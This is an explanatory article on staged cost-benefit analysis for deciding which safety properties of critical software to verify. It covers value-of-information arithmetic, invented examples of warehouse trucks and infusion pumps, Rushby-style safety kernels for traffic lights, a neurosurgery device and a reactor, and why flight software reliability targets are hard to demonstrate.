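# Staged cost-benefit analysis for choosing which safety properties to verify

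## The decision, the terms and a worked estimate

Staged cost-benefit analysis of safety properties is a way to decide whether a guarantee about a system's behaviour is worth its cost. Engineers who build medical devices, aircraft software or operating systems can sometimes prove mathematically that a system will never do a specified dangerous thing. Such proofs take skilled people a long time and can cost more than building the system. Analysts therefore start by assuming that the guarantee holds and estimating the harm it would prevent. They then reduce the estimate to account for what could go wrong, and test the largest remaining doubt cheaply before committing the full sum.

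The underlying trade-off is an old one in manufacturing. According to O'Reilly's *VVT Activities During Design*, Joseph Juran defined "quality cost" in the early 1950s as the cost of checking a product plus the cost of its failures, and suggested that some amount of checking minimizes the total. People who prove programs correct professionally often doubt that proof is worth its cost. For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 practitioners of deductive verification, which means proving that a program conforms to a formal specification, and analysed 29 of the interviews. Ten of the 29 brought up costs and benefits when they explained why so few companies adopt the technique, and one called it "ridiculously expensive". The interviewees were unlikely to be biased against the technique, since 17 of the 30 develop some of the tools they use.

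When asked when verification is useful, 22 of the 29 respondents named the criticality of the software. That is sensible advice, but it is little help in choosing which properties to verify, because a critical system has dozens that could be proved and a company can afford to prove only a few.

### The terms

Safety engineers use "mishap" for an unplanned event that causes death, injury, damage or environmental harm, and "hazard" for a condition that can lead to one. *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993), a survey of how several engineering traditions treat dangerous systems, illustrates the difference with air traffic control. A mid-air collision is a mishap, and it depends partly on how alert the pilots are, which the control system can't control. The system has some control over the distance between aircraft, so its designers try to prevent the hazard of two aircraft coming closer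 than, say, two miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically.

A safety property is a precise statement of what a system must always or never do to prevent a hazard. *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control* (Ammann, 1994) expresses such properties as predicates, conditions that are either true or false of the software's inputs, outputs and current state. For example, "Shut down the reactor if it overheats" is a requirement on the whole plant. The corresponding predicate for the software is that it always issues a shutdown command within some interval after a sensor passes its critical threshold. Someone could try to prove this predicate, but the proof would not cover the sensor's accuracy.

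A guarantee is the claim that a safety property holds in every case that meets stated assumptions. For a driverless warehouse truck, the guarantee might be that the truck never enters a zone marked occupied, provided that its estimate of its own position is right to within ten centimetres and its map of the floor is less than one second old. Nobody could prove the claim without these assumptions, but the guarantee doesn't apply when either one fails, such as when the map is two seconds old.

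Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, and its methods vary greatly in strength. *A Parallel Tempering Approach for Efficient Exploration of the Verification Tradespace* (Xu, Salado and Deng, 2021) defines it broadly as evaluating whether a system or its components fulfil their requirements, which includes testing. A thousand test drives past occupied zones are evidence about those thousand drives. Exhaustive checking covers every state of a model of the truck, if the model is small enough for the computer. A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow. Validation, by contrast, checks whether the system meets the needs of the people who will use it or live with it. A truck can pass verification but fail validation if its specification doesn't protect the warehouse staff.

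A fault of commission is a system doing something it should not have done, such as a truck driving into an occupied aisle. A fault of omission is a system failing to do something it should have done, such as a truck standing still when it ought to deliver a pallet. The distinction matters for cost because measures against commission tend to produce omissions. For example, a truck designed to halt in every doubtful case will halt too often. The distinction also matters for method because Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, concluded that a small protective component can give rigorous guarantees against certain faults of commission. Strictly, engineers separate a fault, the underlying cause, from a failure, the resulting departure from required behaviour. "Commission failure" will mean the event itself, such as the truck driving into the occupied aisle.

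A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In the safety case for the truck, the operator would cite the proof along with test results, floor markings and staff training, and would argue that together they suffice for this warehouse. The argument would not support driving the same truck on a public road. Companies have standards and notations for setting out such arguments.

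### The stages

No publication appears to set out the whole procedure below. Its parts come from hazard analysis, decision theory, research on test planning, and safety case practice.

1. List the hazards, and for each one the safety properties that would rule it out.
2. Find each property's ceiling value: the harm that the guarantee would prevent if it were free, perfect and available today, less any harm it would add.
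3. Discount that value for the chance that the proof fails, that the specification is wrong, or that an assumption turns out false in service.
4. Run a pilot, a cheap first step such as a draft specification or a bounded check, if its result could change the decision and it costs less than it is worth.
5. Decide whether to pay for the full verification.
6. Record the risk that remains.

Hazard analysis supplies the list of safety properties, which soon grows long. Analysts reason backwards from a hazard to its possible causes, or forwards from a hypothetical failure to its consequences, and they grade hazards from catastrophic to negligible. In *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies*, Knight and Wika identified 42 safety policies for an experimental device that steers a small magnet through a patient's brain, and 43 for a university research reactor, including a rule that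 the control rods must not withdraw faster than 1.5 millimetres a second. They sorted the policies into twelve categories and chose six of the categories for enforcement by dedicated software. They weighed costs and benefits without calculating them, and left out the other six because the benefits were smaller and enforcement would have hurt cost, quality assurance and performance.

The ceiling value supplies some of that arithmetic, but the data are hard to find. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) explains that investigators and accountants can measure what a failure cost, while successful verification leaves hardly anything to measure because engineers correct the bugs and the failures never happen. Analysts therefore have to work from past failures of unverified systems and ask whether the property would have prevented each one. They also have to subtract any harm the safeguard itself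 causes. Rushby mentions a fire suppression system that goes off by accident, a new hazard created by the attempt to remove an old one.

The ceiling value is a strict screen and easy to apply. Every later stage lowers it, so an analyst can immediately reject any property whose ceiling is below the cost of proving it.

The discounts in the third stage need separate treatment because they cause different kinds of loss. One risk is that a proof fails. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) warns that some components' formal specifications may be impossible or exceedingly hard to verify, and that the approach may be worthwhile for only a subset of one system's requirements. In the interviews by Brugger and colleagues, nine of 29 practitioners said they consider realizability, meaning whether the proof can realistically be achieved. When a proof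 fails, the company at least knows it and has lost only the money spent on the attempt.

A wrong specification is worse, because the proof succeeds and people become less careful. Rushby notes that, to safety engineers, a system can be perfectly reliable and still unsafe if its required services are specified incorrectly. He cites Nancy Leveson and Charles Perrow, two authorities on accidents, for the claim that most accidents stem from inadequate foresight in design and from poor requirements. If that is right, the discount for a wrong specification should be larger than engineers are inclined to make it. Eleven of the 29 practitioners in the interview study said that verification is feasible only where requirements are well defined, or of limited use where they are not. False assumptions have a similar effect. If the warehouse network slows down or the map goes out of date, the theorem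 is still true but its assumptions no longer hold.

Research on test planning comes closest to the fourth and fifth stages. Xu and colleagues object to the usual practice of fixing a verification plan at the start of a project. The value of each check depends on the results of earlier ones, so a check that looked necessary in the first month may be pointless by the sixth. Salado's *Setbased Design of Verification Strategies* describes the alternative as a loop: work out the best plan on present knowledge, carry out only its first activity, update the probabilities with the result, and repeat. Verification may stop early because confidence is already high enough to deploy, or because it is so low that no later check or repair could raise it enough.

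This work has two limits. First, the number of possible plans grows so fast with the number of checks that Xu and colleagues need a search algorithm to find a nearly optimal one, and they tried theirs on a partial model of a notional satellite instrument. Second, their calculation starts from the revenue that a working system brings in, rather than from the value of a single safety property, which determines whether planning a proof makes sense.

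The record made in the last stage goes into the safety case. Di Francesco and colleagues (2025) end their own procedure in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* by compiling evidence that the remaining risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that it is tolerable and that reducing it further would be disproportionate. A company that skips this step will have trouble explaining later why it chose not to pay for a guarantee that would have prevented an accident.

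### What a pilot is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after learning something rather than before. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set the idea out in detail in 1961, and health economists now use it to choose which medical studies to fund. In the notation of this problem:

VoI = E_z[ max_a E( U(a, θ) | z ) ] − max_a E( U(a, θ) )

Here a is an action open to the decision maker, such as paying for the proof or skipping it, and θ (theta) stands for the unknown facts, such as whether the proof is feasible. U(a, θ) is the payoff, in money, from taking action a when the facts are θ. The result of the pilot is z. E means the expected value, which is the average over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, and E with the subscript z averages over the pilot's possible results. The vertical bar means "given", and max with the subscript a means choosing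 the action that makes the following quantity largest.

The right-hand term describes a decision maker without a pilot, who chooses the action with the highest expected payoff under her current beliefs. In the left-hand term, she sees the pilot's result z, updates her beliefs about θ, and then chooses the best action. Because she doesn't know z in advance, this term averages her expected payoff over the possible results. The difference between the terms is the most she should spend on the pilot. It cannot be negative, because she can ignore z and choose the action she would have chosen without it. It is zero if no possible result would change her choice.

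Di Francesco and colleagues apply the same formula to verifying engineering models, but they use costs instead of payoffs, so each maximum becomes a minimum and the order of subtraction reverses.

Perfect information sets an upper bound on all this, and the reason takes only a few steps. Suppose the decision maker could learn θ itself. She would then choose the best action for each state of the facts and receive max_a U(a, θ). Now compare her with somebody who has seen only z. Whatever action that person picks, its payoff in any particular state θ is at most the best payoff available in that state. An average of smaller numbers is no larger than the average of the bigger ones, so for every result z:

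max_a E( U(a, θ) | z ) ≤ E( max_a U(a, θ) | z )

Averaging both sides over z gives the expected payoff with a pilot on the left and the expected payoff with perfect information on the right. Subtracting max_a E( U(a, θ) ) from each side gives the value of the pilot and the value of perfect information, so the value of any pilot is at most the value of perfect information.

The bound is useful because it is much easier to compute than the value of a real test, which requires modelling every result the test might return. In a lecture to engineering students at MIT, de Neufville gives the obvious rule of rejecting any test that costs more than perfect information would be worth. He adds a rougher rule that a test costing more than half that value is probably not worthwhile either, since real tests are far from perfect. He says he cannot document the figure of one half, so it deserves little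 weight, but the cutoff should surely be lower than the full value of perfect information.

*Value of Information* (Jackson, Presanis and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes perfect information about everything that bears on a decision from perfect information about one quantity in it. The value of learning one quantity exactly is the most that a study of that quantity alone can be worth. A pilot that tests only whether a proof is feasible therefore has a lower limit on its value than perfect information about the whole decision, and a study that also measured the accident rate could be worth more than the pilot. In either case, the figure that matters is the study's value minus its cost.

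Measuring U in money can also misprice information. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) defines the value of perfect information as the most a decision maker would pay for it, and notes that this generally does not equal the difference in expected utility with and without the information. The subtraction in the formula gives the right price for a company that is indifferent to risk, meaning one that values a gamble at its average payoff. A small firm that a $5 million loss would bankrupt would need to adjust the formula.

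### Informing a decision and improving the system

Verification has two benefits that are easy to confuse. It informs decisions, such as whether to put a system into service or fund the rest of a proof, and it leads people to repair the system or design a safer one. Xu (2022), in *Design of Joint Verification-Correction Strategies for Engineered Systems*, distinguishes verification activities, which check a system, from correction activities, which change it through rework, repair or redesign. Planners usually assume that correction automatically follows a failed check. Xu argues that this produces worse plans, because whether and how to correct is a decision with its own costs.

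The actions a in the formula have to include repair. If an analyst lists only "deploy" and "scrap", a check that finds a serious but easily fixed bug seems useful only for scrapping the system in time, so the analyst undervalues the check.

*What is the Basis of Justifiable Verification Costs?*, Halligan's short answer on a training firm's website, gives the example of a system with a 10% chance of failing to comply with its requirements. Non-compliance would cost $10 million, so the expected loss is $1 million. Verification reduces the cost of non-compliance to $1 million and the expected loss to $100,000. A check that is certain to detect the problem is therefore worth up to $900,000, and one with an even chance of detecting it is worth half that. The estimate is crude (for example, it ignores false alarms), but it shows that nearly all of the value can depend on somebody acting on the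 result to correct the problem.

Practitioners report the same thing. In the study by Brugger and colleagues, 12 of the 29 cited finding bugs in code or in a specification when they described a success, and five mentioned that they came to understand the implementation better. Sometimes a quick analysis finds the fault and no proof is necessary. Rushby reports that Leveson and a colleague examined more than 1,250 lines of assembly code from a spacecraft's control system by supposing that the software had caused a disaster and working backwards to see how. In two days, they found a failure scenario that could have destroyed the spacecraft and that an independent group's conventional testing had missed.

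By contrast, a proof about software that already had the property prevents no accidents by itself, because the software's behaviour does not change. The owner gains confidence, which is worth money only if the owner acts on it, for example by withdrawing the human supervisor or cancelling an expensive programme of tests.

### The warehouse trucks

This example and its numbers are invented. A company runs driverless trucks in its warehouses. The trucks have 25 commission failures a year, which cost an average of $200,000 each in injuries, ruined goods and stoppages. An engineer proposes the safety property "never enter a zone marked occupied". From the incident reports, she judges that it would prevent 20 of the 25 failures, because the other five happen outside any marked zone. She also expects it to cause five needless stops a year, at $20,000 each, where somebody has left a zone marked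 by mistake.

The guarantee would prevent 20 × $200,000 = $4.0 million of harm a year and add 5 × $20,000 = $0.1 million, for a net benefit of $3.9 million a year. The company expects to keep the software for three years, so the ceiling value is $11.7 million, ignoring interest.

The proof would cost $5 million, including the changes to the software that make the property true. The engineers put its chance of success at 0.6. If it fails, the company loses the $5 million and the trucks behave as before. Without a pilot, the investment has an expected value of 0.6 × 11.7 − 5 = $2.02 million. This is well above zero, so a company short of time would go ahead without a pilot.

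Suppose, though, that a pilot could settle whether the proof is feasible. With probability 0.6 it is, and the company spends $5 million to gain $11.7 million, a net gain of $6.7 million. With probability 0.4 it is not, and the company spends nothing further. Before the cost of the pilot, the expected value is 0.6 × 6.7 = $4.02 million, compared with $2.02 million without a pilot. The pilot is therefore worth up to $2.0 million, even though the project already had a positive expected value without it.

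*Value of information in risk-return analysis*, a set of lecture slides on biosecurity, gives a quicker way to calculate the same number: the value of information is the probability that the decision changes, times the average saving when it does. Here the decision changes with probability 0.4, and the saving is the $5 million that the company would have wasted. The slides also prove that, for a given spread of possible benefits, information is worth most when the project just breaks even. In the truck example, if the price of the proof rises from $5 million, the value of the pilot rises until the price reaches $7.02 million, where investing without the pilot breaks even and the pilot is worth $2.81 million. The pilot's value then falls, reaching zero at a price of $11.7 million, when even a proof that was certain to succeed would gain nothing.

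If the property prevents 10 failures instead of 20 and everything else stays the same, the ceiling value drops to $1.9 million a year, or $5.7 million over three years. Investing without a pilot now has an expected loss of $1.58 million (0.6 × 5.7 − 5 = −1.58), so without a pilot it is better to do nothing, which yields zero. With a pilot that settles feasibility, the company has a 0.6 chance of gaining $0.7 million, for an expected gain of $0.42 million. If the pilot costs $0.3 million, the expected net gain is $0.12 million. A pilot can therefore be worth running even when the company would otherwise drop the project.

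A second candidate, "never raise the forks while turning", has a ceiling value of $0.9 million over the three years, and its proof would cost $1.5 million. The company drops it without running a pilot, because even a proof that was certain to succeed would lose $0.6 million.

| Invented case, $ million over three years | Ceiling value | Cost of proof | Invest blind | Decide once feasibility is known | Most a pilot is worth |
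|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied zones, 20 failures a year prevented | 11.7 | 5.0 | 2.02 | 4.02 | 2.00 |
| Occupied zones, 10 failures a year prevented | 5.7 | 5.0 | −1.58 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Forks while turning | 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.6 at best | 0 | 0 |

The table's figures assume that the pilot never gives a wrong answer, but real pilots sometimes do. If the pilot is right nine times in ten, whether or not the proof is feasible, it is still worth about $1.40 million with 20 failures prevented, and the case for running it is almost as strong. With 10 prevented, its value falls from $0.42 million to about $0.18 million, which is less than its $0.3 million cost, so the company should not run it. De Neufville's undocumented rule would have given warning of this, because $0.3 million is about 70% of the value of a perfect answer.

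The probability of 0.6 also covers only the first of the three discounts, the chance that the proof succeeds. If there is also a 0.9 chance that the specification is right and the assumptions hold, and the guarantee is worthless otherwise, investing in the original project without a pilot yields $1.32 million instead of $2.02 million. With 10 failures prevented, even a perfect feasibility pilot is worth only about $78,000.

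The three-year horizon matters more than either of these adjustments. Proofs need upkeep when the code changes, and several practitioners told Brugger and colleagues that verification suits software that stays fairly stable. If the company rewrites its truck software after one year and has to discard the proof, the ceiling value is $3.9 million, below the $5 million cost, and the whole project fails at the second stage. An analyst with a week for the estimate could usefully spend part of it asking the software team about their plans.

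If the company goes ahead and the original proof succeeds, five commission failures a year will remain, costing $1.0 million, along with needless halts costing $0.1 million. The safety case should record both, the assumptions about position and map that the guarantee depends on, and who is responsible for checking that those assumptions still hold.

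## A safety kernel that prevents faults of commission

The effort a proof takes depends heavily on how much software it has to cover. If every dangerous command passes through one small component, engineers can prove that component correct and leave the rest of the program unproved. This idea came from computer security. In 1972 the Anderson Panel, a group of security advisers, proposed a "reference monitor", a single mechanism that handles every request to read or change data and rejects those that break the security policy. According to Rushby's survey, such a monitor must enforce the policy correctly, be small enough to analyze completely, be impossible to bypass, and protect itself from unauthorized changes. A security kernel is a stripped-down operating system that meets these requirements, so the programs that run on top of it can be completely untrustworthy without leaking secrets.

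In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby applied the same structure to faults of commission. His safety kernel stands between the control software and the machine. Knight and Wika point out that other designs called safety kernels tend to offer services that keep a system safe if the application uses them properly, whereas Rushby's kernel enforces its rules whatever the application does.

### What the kernel guarantees

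Ammann gives Rushby's formal statement as follows, where P is the safety predicate:

∀α ∈ op* : P(α)

Here op stands for any operation that the software can perform, inside the kernel or outside it, and op* is the set of all sequences of such operations. The symbol α (alpha) stands for one of these sequences, and ∀ means "for every". The statement means that P holds whatever the software does, in whatever order, even if the code outside the kernel is full of bugs. Designers of security kernels make the stronger assumption that an enemy wrote that code.

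Ammann sets two conditions for what he calls a "Rushby kernel": the kernel must control every variable that the predicate mentions, and no behaviour outside the kernel can make the predicate false. "Conflicting traffic lights are never green together" fails the first condition if the kernel is inside the controller, because the predicate is about the lamps and the kernel governs only the commands sent to them. A short circuit can light both greens even when the commands are safe. Traffic lights therefore also have a separate hardware monitor that checks the signals themselves.

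Ammann's own kernel, for a traffic light controller, maintains four predicates:

- In normal operation and in automatic flashing mode, at least one of any two conflicting directions has a red light.
- Outside start-up mode, no light leaves red until every conflicting direction has had its full clearance time.
- In normal operation, no light leaves yellow before its full yellow time has passed.
- After an error, the controller stays in a flashing start-up mode for a minimum period.

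The proof of the clearance rule shows why a small kernel takes little work to verify. There are infinitely many sequences of operations, but a violation can only happen at an operation that changes a light from red to something else. Outside start-up mode, only two kernel operations can do this, one that turns a light green and one that starts automatic flashing. Both have the precondition that the clearance time has passed, and the kernel rejects either operation if it hasn't. Code outside the kernel cannot change the lights directly, so no sequence of operations can break the rule. The kernel has seven operations, while the source code of a real controller can exceed 10 megabytes.

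Ammann's proofs are informal sketches, and they concern the specification rather than the running program. The two differ even in his report, where an excerpt of the program code swaps the permitted values of two data types and so would not compile as printed. A compiler would catch that mistake, but it would not catch a subtler one, which could make the junction dangerous even though the theorem was still true.

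The draft specification also mistakenly required a light to stay green for a minimum time before turning yellow. Ammann removed this requirement, even though it sounds like a safety rule, because an approaching ambulance must be able to cut a green light short. The standard he used allows minimum green times of up to 255 seconds, so a kernel with the draft rule could have been verified and still kept an ambulance waiting for more than four minutes.

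### Why the kernel cannot make something happen

Suppose an engineer wants to guarantee that a waiting car eventually gets a green light. The set op* includes sequences in which the control software never requests that green light, perhaps because the software has crashed. The light stays red in those sequences, so the formal statement of the property cannot hold. The same argument applies to any action that only the application can request, because some sequence in op* omits the request. A junction whose lights all stay red forever satisfies all four of Ammann's predicates.

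Rushby explains that the limit arises because a kernel works mainly by withholding facilities. If the kernel provides no way to turn two conflicting lights green, and no other way exists, then no program above it can do so. But providing a way to turn one light green doesn't make any program use it. Rushby considers the objection that a kernel might enforce desirable behaviour by being the only route to it, but he regards this effect as secondary because it still depends mainly on denying the alternatives. A kernel can force a weapon's software to follow the order "ready, aim, fire", but it cannot ensure that the software aims correctly.

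Engineers could give the kernel a timer and let it act on its own, for example by shutting down an overheating reactor. The guarantee would then also depend on the processor running the kernel on time, the temperature sensor working, and the shutdown mechanism responding. The kernel could also act when it shouldn't, which is a serious problem for monitors in flight software.

Changing the default is often simpler. Rushby repeats an example from Leveson about the protection program of a nuclear reactor, which compares measurements with their limits and marks a measurement as "tripped" if it is out of bounds. Certain combinations of trips shut the reactor down. The obvious program starts with every measurement untripped and checks them one at a time. If it stalls halfway, it may never mark a dangerous reading, and the reactor keeps running. The safer program starts with every measurement tripped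 and clears each one only after finding it within its limit. If this version stalls, the reactor shuts down unnecessarily. (The example assumes a watchdog timer that breaks the processor out of stalls.)

The safer design turns a fault of omission (failing to shut down) into a fault of commission (running without permission), which a kernel can prevent. This works only if shutting down is safe, and it makes needless shutdowns more likely.

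### The neurosurgery device and the reactor

Researchers at the University of Virginia made the fullest attempt to build a kernel of Rushby's kind. Their main test case was the Magnetic Stereotaxis System, an experimental device for brain surgery. Six superconducting electromagnets around the patient's head steer a small magnet, for example towards a tumour, while two X-ray cameras track the magnet.

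Knight, Cass and colleagues began by assuming that the software would be extremely simple (*Testing a Safety-Critical Application*). They had to abandon that assumption because the surgeon needed several high-resolution displays, which led to a network of computers running a good deal of off-the-shelf software. Wika and Knight (1994) therefore designed a kernel to operate among programs that are unreliable or of unknown quality (*A Safety Kernel Architecture*). Engineers would verify the properties of the small kernel instead of verifying everything around it.

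Such a kernel can cover only some of the device's hazards. Faulty software could move the magnet the wrong way and damage brain tissue, which is a fault of commission. If one of the electromagnets failed and distorted the field, the software would have to shut down the others quickly, and failing to do so would be a fault of omission. A small error in calibrating the cameras could produce a large error in the magnet's displayed position. The surgeon might then order a harmful move, and a check on commands to the electromagnets would not catch it, because the software would be doing what the surgeon asked.

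Knight and Wika give examples of the safety policies they collected for this device and for the university's research reactor. Some of these policies are sorted below by the type of fault they address.

| System | Policy | Fault | What enforcement requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgery device | Requested coil current stays between −100 and +100 amps | Commission | Reject the command |
| Neurosurgery device | An X-ray source has been off for 0.2 seconds before it switches on | Commission | Reject the command |
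| Neurosurgery device | Total X-ray dose in an operation stays below 100 millirem | Commission | Keep a running total and reject further exposures |
| Neurosurgery device | Coil currents go to zero if the magnet moves faster than 2.0 mm a second | Omission | Measure the speed and act in time |
| Reactor | Control rods withdraw no faster than 1.5 mm a second | Commission | Reject the command |
| Reactor | The reactor shuts down if coolant flow falls below 3,400 litres a minute | Omission | Measure the flow and act in time |
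| Reactor | The regulating rod's position changes at least once a second to suit the power output | Omission | Calculate and make the right adjustment |

A kernel could enforce four of the seven examples printed for the neurosurgery device simply by rejecting commands. Two require it to cut the current, and one, which keeps the currents within 5 amps of their predicted values, could require either. The reactor's examples look less suited to a kernel, since only one of the eight is a plain prohibition. Five require a shutdown, one requires continual adjustment of the regulating rod, and one concerns whether the reactor responds to its controls. These examples are too few to establish the proportions among all 85 policies, but they suggest that an analyst who counts only plain prohibitions will undervalue a kernel for a reactor, because the shutdown rules can become rules about permission to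 keep running. The rule for the regulating rod is different, because adjusting the rod correctly is the ordinary work of the control software.

The prototype kernel enforced the policies closest to the devices, including those on device failure and software error. It left out policies on operator input, configuration data and the information the operator sees, so it probably would not have prevented the calibration accident.

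In the 1995 dissertation *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies*, Wika concluded that a kernel can feasibly enforce a significant set of policies, those directly related to the operation of devices, even when certain other components fail. Wika also showed that engineers could write the policies in a special-purpose language and generate the kernel's source code from them mechanically. The policies for a brain surgery device and a reactor were similar in form and differed mostly in their details, so a company might be able to spread the cost of the generator over several products.

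There is less evidence that the kernel works than that it can be built. Knight reports in *Safety Analysis* that the team integrated the kernel into the neurosurgery software and that tests showed "excellent performance". But the device was still experimental, so there were no accident records to compare with and without the kernel. Wika's dissertation defines the verification issues and demonstrates that several methods of analysis and testing are feasible, but this is well short of a proof.

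A proof would have been valuable because the system's safety depends on the kernel. *Enforcing safety policies in advanced digital reactor control systems* (1994), on the same group's reactor work, claims that if the kernel operates correctly, the system will comply with its safety policies whatever most of the software does. In Knight and Wika's slides, the kernel runs on an operating system, which engineers would also have to assume operates correctly unless they used one with its own proof, such as seL4.

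### Estimating the gain

To find the maximum value of a kernel, an analyst starts with a list of hazards, the number of failures each causes in a year and the average cost of a failure. She marks each hazard as commission or omission and sets aside the omissions, except those she can turn into a rule about permission to continue. She then removes any commission hazard, such as a surgeon acting on a false picture, that depends on facts the kernel can't observe.

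An analyst estimating the kernel's benefit also has to exclude the harm that existing safeguards already prevent. For example, the hardware monitor for traffic lights that Ammann describes enforces the same minimum delay of 2.6 seconds between conflicting green lights at every junction. If a traffic engineer has specified four seconds of yellow and two of clearance for a particular approach, a delay of five seconds is unsafe. The monitor would accept it, whereas a kernel with access to the full specification would reject it. The analyst should therefore credit the kernel with preventing accidents caused by delays between 2.6 and six seconds, but not by shorter delays, which the monitor already catches.

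Finally, she subtracts the harm from blocked actions. This harm is easy to underestimate, because even a correct block leaves something undone. Ammann discusses a published traffic light program that, in one scenario, switches the north-south light straight from green to red and then gives east-west traffic a green light. His kernel would reject the order to turn red because the light had not been yellow. It would then reject the east-west green because the north-south light was still green. Nobody crashes, but the east-west drivers sit at a red light until some other part of the software recovers. The kernel turns a commission failure into an omission failure, so the gain is the difference in harm between the two.

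In symbols, the ceiling value for one year is:

V = N × c − (N + W) × s

N is the number of commission failures the kernel would block, and c is the average harm each would have caused. W is the number of harmless actions it would block by mistake, and s is the average harm from blocking an action, rightly or wrongly. Because s applies to correct blocks too, 20 correct stops a year at $20,000 each would reduce the warehouse trucks' annual benefit from $3.9 million to $3.5 million.

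At a hypothetical hospital, infusion pumps, which feed drugs into patients' veins, cause 60 harmful incidents a year. In 24 of them, a pump stopped or failed to start, which a kernel can't prevent. In six more, a nurse had loaded the wrong drug, which the pumps cannot detect. The other 30 were overdoses that a kernel could have blocked, and they cost an average of $40,000 each. The engineers also expect the kernel to block 200 legitimate high doses a year.

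For most drugs, a blocked dose means a short delay while a nurse checks the settings, which costs perhaps $500. The kernel then prevents $1.2 million of harm and adds 230 × $500 = $115,000 in delay costs, so its ceiling value is $1.085 million a year.

Now suppose that all these pumps deliver a drug that keeps up the blood pressure of very ill patients, for whom even a brief interruption is dangerous. If the average harm from a block is $8,000, the kernel adds $1.84 million of harm to prevent $1.2 million, for a net loss of $640,000 a year. It breaks even when the average harm is about $5,200 per block. A more accurate predicate would help. If the engineers halved the number of mistaken blocks to 100, the loss would become a gain of $160,000. Proving the kernel more rigorously would not help, because it would already be doing what its specification requires.

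W is likely to be the least reliable estimate in this calculation, because incident reports record overdoses that happened, not legitimate doses that a kernel would have blocked. A good pilot would be to run the draft predicate over the pumps' past logs and count how often it would have intervened. This would give the hospital a reasonable estimate with little effort and no need for a proof.

### Systems that cannot safely stop

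Knight, in *Software Development for Safety-Critical Medical Applications*, observes that in many medical applications, reduced function or even no function is acceptable as long as nobody is harmed. Blocking a command does little harm in these systems, so a kernel suits them well. Rushby gives aircraft flight control as the standard example of a system that has no safe alternative to normal service. A kernel that blocked any command to pitch the nose down sharply near the ground would prevent some crashes, but it would also block a pilot who had to lower the nose to recover from a stall.

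Traffic lights lie somewhere in between. They can fall back on a flashing mode, but Ammann treats an interruption of service as a safety concern in itself. He therefore argues for putting a kernel inside the controller even though the hardware monitor exists. Drivers always see the failure when the hardware monitor intervenes. The kernel can block an unsafe command before it leaves the controller, which does less harm because the software has a chance to recover, possibly before any driver notices.

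Designers of systems that must keep working rely on redundancy instead. Several components calculate the same command and a majority vote decides, so the system can keep running if one fails. Rushby quotes the engineers' shorthand "fail-op, fail-op, fail-safe", which means that the system must remain fully operational after each of the first two failures and may drop to a merely safe state only after the third. Redundancy provides the continued service that a kernel can't, but it is much less certain to help when every copy contains the same software mistake.

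A kernel can still be worthwhile on an aircraft if it blocks only actions that no flight ever requires, such as one program overwriting another's memory. Blocking such overwrites has almost no downside, and Rushby notes that simple memory protection and control over communication between programs can do much to stop a fault in one component from spreading to others. For an aircraft, an analyst should begin with prohibitions that are harmless to enforce, even if other items on the hazard list have caused more expensive accidents.

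## Flight software and the chance that a program is free of faults

The value of proving flight software correct depends on how low its failure rate must be. Aviation regulators call a failure "catastrophic" if it would prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely. They require such a failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the operating life of an aircraft type, which means about one chance in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

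Rushby (2009) explains where the figure comes from in *Software Verification and System Assurance*. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours. If engineers find ten potentially catastrophic failures in each of ten subsystems, each of those 100 failures can have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness gets the same number by dividing a target of one accident per ten million hours among 100 failure conditions.

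This still allows some catastrophes. If all 100 failures occurred at exactly the permitted rate, the expected number of catastrophes over the fleet's lifetime would be one, or ten for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) offered the number in 1988 as voluntary guidance to aid engineering judgement, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced that guidance, is also voluntary. In Europe, according to the training firm Sassofia (2024), 10⁻⁹ is the upper limit for the average probability per flight hour.

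Testing cannot show that software meets this target. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Testers running ten copies at once would wait an average of 114,155 years to see one failure, which is too few for a decent estimate. This requirement is ten times stricter than the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but at that figure the average wait is still more than 11,000 years.

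In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the number of bugs removed rose from one to six. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from this trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing is much more practical for systems that receive inputs less often than flight control systems, which receive ten or more a second. If a system receives one input a day and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, the test takes 16 months.

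Rushby puts the practical limit of random testing at a failure rate of about 10⁻⁴, and even that requires test cases to occur as often as they would in real operation. One proposal for getting past this limit was to have three teams write the same program separately. If each version failed one time in a thousand and the failures were independent, all three would fail together one time in a billion. Experiments showed that the failures are not independent, because some inputs are hard for every team. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, note that Airbus has used diverse software in its flight controls for years, apparently without a critical failure in those systems. Diversity probably helps, but nobody can tell how much it helps a particular aircraft.

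### A probability of perfection

Since regulators cannot measure such low failure rates, they prescribe how developers should work. DO-178B, the guidelines for airborne software when Rushby wrote, set 57 objectives for software at Level C, 65 at Level B and 66 at Level A. These levels correspond to permitted failure rates of roughly 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per hour. Moving from Level B to Level A adds one objective, a more thorough kind of test coverage, and supposedly makes failure a hundred times less likely. Rushby found this hard to explain if the objectives are evidence of reliability.

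The statistician Bev Littlewood had suggested a different reading in 2000, that the objectives are evidence that the software is perfect. "Perfect" here means that it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it is in service. A correct program, one that meets its written requirements, may still not be perfect, because those requirements may be wrong. An assessor only has to say how likely a program is to be perfect, not believe that it is.

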